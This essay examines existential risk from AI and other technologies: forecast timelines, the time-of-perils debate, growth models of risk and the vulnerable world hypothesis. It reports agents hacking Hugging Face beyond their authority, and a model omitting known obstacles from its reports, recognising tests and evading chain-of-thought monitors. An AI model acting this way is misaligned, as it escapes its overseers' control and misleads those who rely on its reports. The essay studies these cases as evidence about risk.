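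They also disagree about how to tell when AI is close. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So in August they began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers. People who agree with Naam that benchmarks exaggerate real ability have good reason to expect a later date.

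The resources behind AI may also grow more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected slower growth in training compute and the number of human researchers. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward takes up a sizeable share of companies' compute and can no longer expand so quickly. However, METR's findings at Anthropic show that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute.

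The date of a survey also matters. The AI researchers answered in 2023, and FRI's panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report. But new evidence hasn't always pointed the same way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July their preliminary figure was 75%. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone whose median date moves that much in a year should also have expected to be wrong by several years. Kokotajlo did allow for this in January, when he gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

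### When the risk could peak

The risk could peak before or after AGI arrives. An AI could be dangerous without being able to do most jobs, and one that could do most jobs might still be unable to overpower humanity. If a Superhuman AI Researcher quickly produced superintelligence, the risk would peak soon afterwards. If the last steps took decades, it might not peak until mid-century or later.

Someone who can't decide between early and late arrival should average the risks, not the dates, because averaging the dates would wrongly put all the danger somewhere in the middle. If the second and third rows of the arrival table are equally likely, the average risk is 0.31 percentage points a year from 2027 to 2036, and 0.06 points a year for the thirty years after that. The risk is highest in the first decade even though the slower forecast gets equal weight.

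For the coming year, the answer depends on both factors.

| Chance that the system leads to catastrophe | 1% chance of arrival this year | 5% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

The highest figure in the table is 2,500 times the lowest. Given METR's findings, a 1% chance of arrival in the next year seems too low. A 50% chance seems too high, because AI would have to overcome its weakness in judgement within months and then become dangerous almost at once. A chance of a few per cent, combined with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, gives an existential risk of a few tenths of a per cent for the year. This estimate is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But even the lowest figure is about ten times the yearly existential risk from nuclear war implied by Ord's estimate of one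 in 1,000 per century.

### What can be observed now

Autonomous agents carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026. METR's *Featured Research* includes an investigation of one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acted outside their authority, and their developers did not prevent it.

These incidents reached the second step, real-world effects, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence from a hazard to an existential outcome. They did not spread widely, and people stopped them. As with the false alarms of the Cold War, we can't estimate a probability from them, because nobody knows how much more capable the agents would have had to be before people could no longer stop them.

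Developers also publish thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's assessment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement. It is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the self-improvement threshold. Models meeting these thresholds is evidence that dangerous abilities are growing, but a model can meet one without tending to misuse the ability.

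The companies set these thresholds and usually judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey.

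Evidence about alignment is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

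If a model can recognise tests, good results can be almost worthless as evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has dangerous goals, and that a safe model would always pass a certain test. If a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If it would pass 90% of the time because it recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. OpenAI's results don't show that its models have dangerous goals, but they make that possibility harder to rule out.

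### The sceptics' case, and how well it has lasted

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that the case for existential risk has no empirical support. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. He also wrote that people had produced every major new design, and that performance had improved smoothly as companies bought more compute. He thinks talk of extinction distracts the public from existing harms, such as lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

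Part of this argument is already dated. METR now has evidence of an acceleration that training compute doesn't explain, and at least one OpenAI researcher credits an agent with important ideas. El Louadi also cites shrinking yearly gains on a well-known exam for language models, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, as a sign of diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

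El Louadi is still right that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement without human help, or a misaligned system that came close to killing large numbers of people. He thinks sixty years without either should make us more sceptical. Whether it should depends on what believers expected. Anyone who predicted an intelligence explosion by 1985 was wrong, but someone who thought it would need the computers of the 2030s expected these sixty years to be quiet. The absence of a catastrophe before the first dangerous system arrives is weak evidence about what will happen afterwards.

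Other sceptics question where the fear came from. Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that too many people interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. Many worried researchers learned that story from one another, so their views shouldn't each count as independent evidence, but the story could still be true.

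Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, says we are "very far away" from an AI that could escape and kill millions, and that he would worry much more about a virus. As a judgement about today's systems, this is consistent with METR's view that their catastrophic risk is low, and people who fear a future spike in risk mostly agree. But they dispute that such an AI is "very far away", and the evidence from November 2026 makes Etzioni's claim harder to defend on that point.

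The sceptics' strongest objection is that it is unclear how an AI disaster would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger seriously, note that people live in many places and conditions, so even an unprecedented catastrophe would not automatically kill everyone. We cannot learn from the 2026 incidents whether any survivors could adapt.

But if a few companies or governments permanently seized power, that would also be an existential catastrophe, and it could begin with the concentration of power that El Louadi considers the real danger.

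## If humanity gets through this period, will the risk fall and stay low?

Even if humanity survives the arrival of dangerous AI, it will still have to survive every century after that. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is unusually high now but will fall to a lasting low level. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this is probably false. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he notes that people usually call the present dangerous because new technologies have unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what would cause that.

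### How fast the risk has to fall

Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the total area under the risk curve is finite, and a hazard rate can fall towards zero too slowly for that. Consider two hazard rates per century, with t in centuries:

h(t) = 0.2/(1 + t)²  and  h(t) = 0.2/(1 + t)

Both curves start at 0.2. The area under the first curve, from now until the end of time, is 0.2, so humanity has a probability of exp(−0.2), or about 82%, of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The area under the second curve up to time t is 0.2 ln(1 + t), which grows without limit, so humanity's chance of avoiding one until time t is (1 + t)^(−0.2), which shrinks towards zero.

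| Chance of surviving for | Hazard stays at 0.2 | Hazard 0.2/(1 + t) | Hazard 0.2/(1 + t)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 82% | 87% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 14% | 62% | 83% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500 million | 40% | 82% |
| 1 million years | Practically zero | 16% | 82% |
| Ever | Zero | Zero | 82% |

On the middle path, the median time to catastrophe is only 3,100 years from the start, even though the hazard falls to one-eleventh of its starting level in the first thousand years. People alive at that point might well believe that the time of perils was over.

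A hazard that never drops below some positive floor also makes catastrophe certain eventually. But this matters less to someone who would settle for a very long future rather than an endless one. If the risk stayed at a floor of one in a million per century, the median time to catastrophe would be about 69 million years.

The risk also has to fall soon. Thorstad uses a risk of 20% a century to represent a pessimistic view. At that rate, humanity would have a 64% chance of getting through two centuries, an 11% chance of getting through ten, and about a one in 70,000 chance of getting through fifty.

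### Wisdom and institutions

Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because it had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Toby Ord agrees, and hopes that humanity will reach existential security, a condition in which people keep the risk low. He compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A civilisation could acquire these virtues through its institutions even if its members were no wiser than people are now.

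Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such wisdom should grow dramatically, or how it would reduce the risk so much. He grants that some countries have created citizens' assemblies or commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. He also argues that unity would give governments far too little additional reason to reduce existential risk. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and so at most twenty times as much reason to act.

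This calculation leaves out much of what unity could do. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that countries fight wars and pay for armies only because they fail to cooperate. A united world would have no use for nuclear arsenals, so it would remove a source of danger as well as care more about the danger that remained.

Still, Thorstad is right that someone has to show how humanity would reach existential security. There are small signs of greater caution. Some physicists once defended particle collider experiments by arguing that any risk of disaster was at worst comparable to natural extinction risks. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), that argument would meet much stronger resistance today because of institutes that study existential risk. But the New START nuclear treaty lasted only 15 years, and existential security would need institutions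 that last, or reliably replace themselves, for thousands of years.

### Protective technology

Shulman thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long, mainly because technology will protect people better. Cheap sensors, barriers and sterilisation could stop any pathogen from spreading. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could feed themselves through the cold that followed. If small communities could make everything they needed, they could rebuild after a disaster without waiting for global trade to recover.

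These reasons are more specific than an appeal to wisdom, and some of the technology already exists, such as systems for cleaning indoor air. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also list technological solutions among the ways progress can reduce risk.

Thorstad replies that protective technology can be dangerous too. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and Thorstad expects mining companies and armies to want such systems. Ord puts the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million over a century. If a deflection system had a one in 100,000 chance per century of causing a fatal impact, through malice or error, building it would increase the total risk from impacts about tenfold.

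Clean air has no such drawback, so the objection applies to only some protective technologies. A more general problem is that Shulman's list mostly covers dangers people already know about. Ord estimates a one in 30 chance that unforeseen human-made dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Nobody can design a specific defence against a danger they haven't imagined, so only broad protections, such as the ability to rebuild from scratch, would help.

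### Settling other planets

Sagan believed that every surviving civilisation has to spread into space, because one disaster could destroy a civilisation on a single planet. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that settling space is the only way to survive in the long term, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to settle Mars.

This argument depends on whether disasters on different planets would be independent. If each of two planets had a 10% chance of being destroyed over some period, and the disasters were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. But if there were a 5% chance of a disaster that destroyed both planets, and each also had a 5% chance of a separate disaster, the chance of losing both would be 5.2%, even though each planet's risk would still be about 10%. Adding a third or fourth planet would barely reduce the chance of losing them all, because the 5%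 risk of a shared disaster would remain.

Settling other planets could help humanity survive an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption on Earth, but Thorstad points out that natural dangers contribute very little to high estimates of existential risk. Ord puts the natural risk at about one in 10,000 over the next hundred years and the total risk at one in six, with most of it coming from AI and engineered pandemics. A superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars too. Some writers also argue that settlement would raise the risk, for example by leading to new wars.

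Ćirković argues more convincingly that, in the distant future, people in other star systems might have years to prepare for a disaster that started near the Sun, if nothing can travel faster than light. Thorstad accepts that this could protect our very distant descendants, but the protection would take many thousands of years to arrive. Settling space therefore can't end a time of perils quickly, though it could help keep the risk low afterwards if something else got humanity through the first few centuries.

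### A powerful AI or a single authority

Many people who expect the risk to fall think advanced AI will bring it down. If humanity survived the creation of a superintelligent AI that shared human goals, the AI could help prevent pandemics, wars and the creation of hostile AI systems. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-maker, such as an AI or a world government, powerful enough to prevent any threat to its own control. Shulman suggests that AI systems could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

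Thorstad leaves this argument aside because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. This is a large omission, because his doubts apply to versions of the time of perils hypothesis that don't rely on AI, while for many supporters AI is the main reason to believe the hypothesis.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that the danger from superintelligence may be a single trial. Either nobody can build it, or humanity survives building it, or humanity doesn't. In the first two cases, this danger will not return. This usual reasoning about transition risks works only if the first safe system also makes every later system safe; otherwise, each more capable model is a new trial.

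Such systems could also be dangerous to operate once they exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models both the hazard of building a stronger AI and the monthly hazard of operating it. In its main scenario, safety research has to make the most capable model 57 times less dangerous to keep the hazard near 1% a month. The 57 deserves little weight because the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements. But if a hazard of 1% a month lasted, the chance of catastrophe would be 11% in a year, and the median time to catastrophe would be less than six years. Safety research would therefore have to keep reducing the hazard long after the first dangerous system arrived.

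A singleton is the only proposal that directly explains why the risk would stay low, since a singleton could stop anyone from reversing the measures that lowered it. But a bad singleton would be just as permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be very effective at preventing nuclear war, but it would still destroy most of humanity's potential.

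### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Some kinds of pollution rise as a country industrialises and fall once it is rich, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. Poor people care most about consuming more, but as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) proposes that existential risk follows the same pattern. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the time of perils hypothesis.

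In the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner published in December 2024, technology A grows at a constant rate. Society can convert all of it into consumption or give some up for safety. If x is the share it keeps, between 0 and 1, then its consumption C and its hazard rate δ are

C = Ax  and  δ = δ̄A^α x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. The model assumes that α is positive and that β is greater than both α and 1.

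Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if society consumes only as much as before and spends the whole gain on safety, x halves, and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. Because β is greater than α, a society with better technology can always consume as much as before and be safer.

In the model, how much safety people would buy depends partly on how useful an extra dollar of consumption is to them. That usefulness is proportional to C^(−γ), where C is consumption. Doubling consumption makes an extra dollar half as useful if γ is 1, and about a third as useful if γ is 1.5.

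An imaginary planner now chooses x to get the best balance between consumption and survival. A 1% increase in consumption brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β per cent, which costs βδv, where v is the value of civilisation's whole future. When the planner is giving up some consumption for safety, the benefit and the cost have to be equal, so

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

The long-run hazard therefore depends on γ.

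| Value of γ | Value of the future, v | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Grows as fast as C^(1−γ) | Settles above zero | Zero |
| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to time | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| More than 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Falls exponentially | Above zero |

When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly, like 0.2/(1 + t). When γ is greater than 1, consumption keeps growing but the value of the future barely increases, so the planner accepts less and less risk for further growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

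While society is poor, an extra dollar of consumption is so useful that the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As society gets richer, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, existential risk is about 0.1% a year today and peaks at a little under 0.2% a year in about 2049, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. They chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear, so the date is not a forecast.

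In the long run, the simulated hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk therefore comes after the peak. Even if the model is right, the time of perils could last for centuries, well past the worst year.

### Does the newer model answer Thorstad?

Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, in which the hazard rose with consumption and fell with the output of a separate safety sector. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, an EA Forum discussion of that version, explains that catastrophe was inevitable if consumption raised the hazard much more strongly than safety spending lowered it.

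Thorstad objected that consumption isn't the main source of existential risk. It drives climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come mainly from advances in technology. He also doubted that shifting workers and research into safety would always reduce the risk, since more workers can't stop an asteroid without new technology, which may itself be dangerous. And he doubted that governments would choose the best policy.

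Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right as far as the cause of the risk is concerned, because in this model better technology directly raises the hazard if the share that society gives up for safety stays the same. They also show that risk can rise and fall in the same way when the danger comes from developing new technologies instead of living with them.

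The claim is less convincing on the second objection. The model sets β greater than α, which assumes that society can always make itself safe enough to outweigh the danger from new technology. That assumption is much of what Thorstad disputes. If β were no greater than α, humanity could survive only if its consumption fell towards zero. An appendix relaxes many of the other assumptions, but it still requires the hazard to respond at least as strongly to caution as to technology.

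Some evidence suggests that β is high. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that well-chosen spending of $400 billion over ten years would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this would cost about 0.06% of world consumption and cut the risk by at least 5%, which implies a β of about 87. But the first measures a society buys are usually the cheapest. The long-run result depends on whether caution would still work so well against the technology of the year 2500, which we can't infer from this estimate.

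The third objection remains because the newer model still assumes the best possible policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that bad policy could weaken or reverse some of their conclusions.

### Who would pay for safety?

Safety from existential risk is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. A country that works to prevent pandemics bears the whole cost of that work but receives only part of the benefit, so Thorstad expects every country to spend too little. Politicians who face an election within a few years also have little reason to protect people who will live in the 25th century.

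Shulman makes the same point more forcefully in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, saying that treating policy as one collective decision assumes away nearly all of the problem. A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars and would have prepared for COVID-19 after earlier coronavirus outbreaks. Real governments, however rich, may accept a dangerous technology because they fear a rival will get it first.

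The world seems to spend much less on reducing existential risk than a careful planner would. Ord estimated that in 2020 it spent about $100 million a year specifically on this, or about 0.00014% of its consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what people give up for safety, because it leaves out regulations and spending that also serves other purposes. Even so, the gap is very large. In some scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid quite small risks of extinction from AI.

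The planner model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the world is made up of twenty equal countries, and each pays for its own caution but receives only a twentieth of the benefit. With the simulation's other settings unchanged, the hazard still rises and then falls, but it peaks about 110 years later and about nine times as high. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever drops from 65% to about 2%. So risk could follow a Kuznets curve and still fall too late to prevent catastrophe. The example also suggests that Thorstad was too quick to dismiss a twentyfold gain from world unity, since in this model that gain turns almost certain catastrophe into probable survival.

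Fear of extinction could make the problem worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who acknowledge the risk have less incentive to prevent it. Someone who expects to die but cares about their descendants still has a reason to invest in the future, whereas someone who expects everyone to die has a reason to consume now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model includes this effect, because the planner values each future year less if humanity is less likely to reach it. The effect makes the planner less cautious, but the risk still eventually falls. A society that became too pessimistic too early could still delay the spending that would have saved it.

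*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that economic models in which people buy more safety as they get richer seem consistent with the data. But evidence about private safety, such as safer cars, is a weak guide to how much the world will spend on existential risk, because nobody can buy protection from a rogue AI without protecting everyone else.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

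In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Millions of people would have been able to destroy a city, and some of them would have done it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but that was luck, since nobody could have known it before doing the physics.

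Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology whatever the consequences. He does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

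By "devastation" he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, so the hypothesis could be true even if existential risk stayed fairly low. But a technology that let individuals devastate civilisation once would probably let them do it again, and the survivors might never achieve a lasting recovery.

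The hypothesis is a particular problem for the Kuznets curve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a single choice of x controls the danger for the whole world, but with one of Bostrom's black balls, the danger depends on the least careful person who has the technology. If 99% of laboratories followed the best safety rules and the remaining 1% followed none, the average level of caution would be a poor measure of the risk. Growing wealth might even give more people access to the technology.

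Bostrom's remedies are surveillance good enough to stop anyone from using a black ball, and global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate. He recognises that both could lead to tyranny. So someone who believes the vulnerable world hypothesis can still expect the risk to fall, but only through political changes that create a new existential risk. In some cases, broad defences may be a less dangerous remedy. If every building could stop airborne disease, for example, an engineered virus might never become a black ball.

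### More than one peak

The risk could also fall after the present period and then rise again. Today's dangerous technologies will not be the last, and after a century of low risk, governments might stop paying for protection. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that every major capability a generally intelligent species gains brings a corresponding existential risk. If so, each new field of science could start another time of perils.

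The paper tentatively connects this idea with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that at least one step towards a widespread civilisation must be extremely unlikely, and called it the Great Filter. If intelligent species usually destroy themselves, the filter may still be ahead of us. But it could just as well be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore weak evidence about our future. And even if every intelligent species soon gains the ability to destroy itself, some may not do so.

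As with a single curve, humanity can survive an endless series of peaks only if their total area is finite. If every peak carried a one in six chance of catastrophe, humanity would have no chance of surviving for ever. But if the first peak carried that risk and each later peak had half the area of the one before, humanity would have a 69% chance of surviving them all. So humanity could have a long future despite repeated peaks, provided that people learn enough from each one to make the next much less dangerous.

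Nobody has shown whether the risk will fall fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving for ever. Someone who is unsure should average over the possible curves. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hazard follows 0.2/(1 + t)² and a 70% chance that it follows 0.2/(1 + t), with t in centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving for a million years is then about 36%, much better than if the risk were certain to follow the second, slower-falling curve. Its chance of surviving for ever is about 25%, all of which comes from the first curve.

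## Would faster or slower technological progress lower the total risk?

If the hazard will eventually fall, humanity may lower the total risk by reaching the safer period sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually improves the odds of long-run survival, even when it makes the next few decades riskier. Their argument is strong for dangers that build up over time, such as nuclear arsenals. It is much weaker for the creation of superhuman AI, which may be more dangerous if people rush it.

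### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology in which the hazard is 0.2% a year. If that takes fifty years, the cumulative risk is 0.1, and humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through. If progress is twice as fast, it takes twenty-five years, the cumulative risk is 0.05, and the chance rises to 95%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by adding up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology is improving when it gets there. The cumulative risk is then

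X = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA.

The speed is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each level. This holds even if technology is about to become more dangerous. A sudden leap forward would immediately raise the hazard, and people alive at the time might conclude that it had made them less safe. But it would also remove the risk humanity would have faced during the years it skipped. In the simulation behind the existential risk Kuznets curve, a ten-year leap today raises the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.12%, but the chance of surviving forever rises from about 65% to almost 66%.

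If the total area under the curve is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the end, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that, though a permanent one might. For example, the curve 0.2/(1 + t), with t in centuries, falls too slowly for humanity to survive for ever. Suppose it falls because the technology level, A, rises by one unit a century, so that the hazard is 0.2/(1 + A). If technology grew exponentially instead, with 1 + A multiplying by about 2.7 every century, the total area would be 0.2, and humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving for ever.

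Stopping progress would leave the hazard at its current level, so catastrophe would be certain eventually. Going back wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world returning to its state in 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. Humanity would then have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and after enough repeats, one would presumably end in catastrophe. Progress can also be too slow. With the simulation's settings, catastrophe is certain unless technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, so adding the same amount of technology every year would not be enough.

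These results are about surviving forever, but a very long future might be good enough. If the world could stop at a hazard of 0.001% a year, the median time to catastrophe would be about 69,000 years. Stopping at 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for today, is much less attractive because the median would be only about 690 years. They acknowledge that when catastrophe is inevitable, acceleration can bring it closer.

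### When speed adds to the danger

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog commentary, concludes from this argument that slowing technology down usually raises the total risk. That conclusion is too strong, because the argument depends on the assumption that only the level of technology affects the hazard. Going through a dangerous transition sooner doesn't necessarily make it safer.

The economist Charles Jones modelled risky research in 2016 as a game of Russian roulette, in which each experiment has a fixed chance of killing everyone. In this model, running the same experiments over ten years is as dangerous as running them over a hundred. Only stopping reduces the risk, because humanity then avoids the later experiments.

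Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a hazard that rises with the speed of progress, in proportion to Ȧ^ζ. The time spent at each level is still proportional to 1/Ȧ, so the cumulative transition risk is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as in Jones's model. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. That could happen if hurried developers skipped tests or started each experiment before anyone understood the last one.

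Good policy could make faster progress less dangerous. When more experiments run at once, society has more reason to pay for safety, and one precaution may cover several of them. Monitoring waste water for new viruses, for example, protects against leaks from every laboratory in the area. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society is giving up some consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, that limit is 5, compared with 1 without a policy response. They acknowledge that their formula overstates the benefit of shared precautions, since each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment.

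Some safety measures also take a certain number of years however fast technology moves. Countries need time to negotiate treaties and to learn to trust inspections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument in which technology accelerates but safety measures keep to a fixed schedule. In a version that starts from a hazard of 0.1 a century, technology grows as (1 + t)^k and safety measures divide the hazard by (1 + t)²:

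h(t) = 0.1 × (1 + t)^k/(1 + t)².

If k is 0.5, the total area is 0.2 and humanity has an 82% chance of surviving forever. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the area becomes infinite and the chance drops to zero.

The basic argument therefore applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. Recent progress has been very uneven. By METR's estimate, Anthropic has roughly doubled the pace at which it improves its models, while arms control has not sped up as much. Within AI, too, capabilities may be easier to accelerate than safety, because it is much easier for a machine to check whether a program works than whether another machine is trustworthy.

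### How fast is safest?

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM quotes, they explain that this rate may be finite if faster research raises transition risk, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The safest speed of progress can be above zero and still much slower than today's. Suppose that doubling the speed halves the total state risk but doubles the total transition risk, as it would if ζ were 2. The safest speed, as a multiple of today's, is then the square root of the state risk divided by the transition risk, both measured at today's speed. The table gives two invented cases and two based on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years.

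| State risk | Transition risk | Safest speed | Cumulative risk at today's speed | Cumulative risk at the safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.4 times today's | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Today's | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.037 (nuclear war, environmental damage and engineered pandemics) | 0.105 (AI) | 0.6 times today's | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.003 (nuclear war and environmental damage) | 0.105 (AI) | One-sixth of today's | 0.11 | 0.04 |

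On Ord's figures, humanity would be safer if it approached superhuman AI more slowly than it is now, but only if a slower transition would itself be less dangerous. If ζ were 1, the risk from AI would be the same at any speed, and faster progress would be safer because it would reduce the state risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can't determine the value of ζ for AI, which depends on whether people would use the extra time to make the systems safer.

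*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion of the earlier model, includes the objection that speeding up may not help if the peak ahead is very high, as it could be with AGI. A high peak alone doesn't defeat the argument for speeding up, because halving the time spent at a high hazard prevents more risk than halving the time spent at a low one. The objection succeeds if crossing the peak faster makes it higher, or if humanity could stop before reaching it. The same discussion suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner could accept this, since they say their results are no argument against regulating the use of dangerous technologies.

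### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he mostly favours short delays, because there he considers only the interests of people already alive.

He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation could kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually be fatal without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI that shared human goals might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including the effects of ageing.

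Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone, would therefore lengthen the average remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

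It may be better still to wait for safety research. Bostrom first assumes that such research lowers the danger of a launch by a constant proportion each year. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the danger falls. Waiting prevents some deaths from AI but costs some deaths from everything else. It follows from his equations that the best time to launch is when the danger has fallen to

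p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

| Danger falls each year by | Launch when it reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If research is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile unless the danger is extreme, whereas a short wait is enough if research is very fast. Bostrom's other versions of the model change how long it is best to wait but not this general pattern. For example, caring less about the distant future favours a later launch, unless life after a successful launch would be much better than life now.

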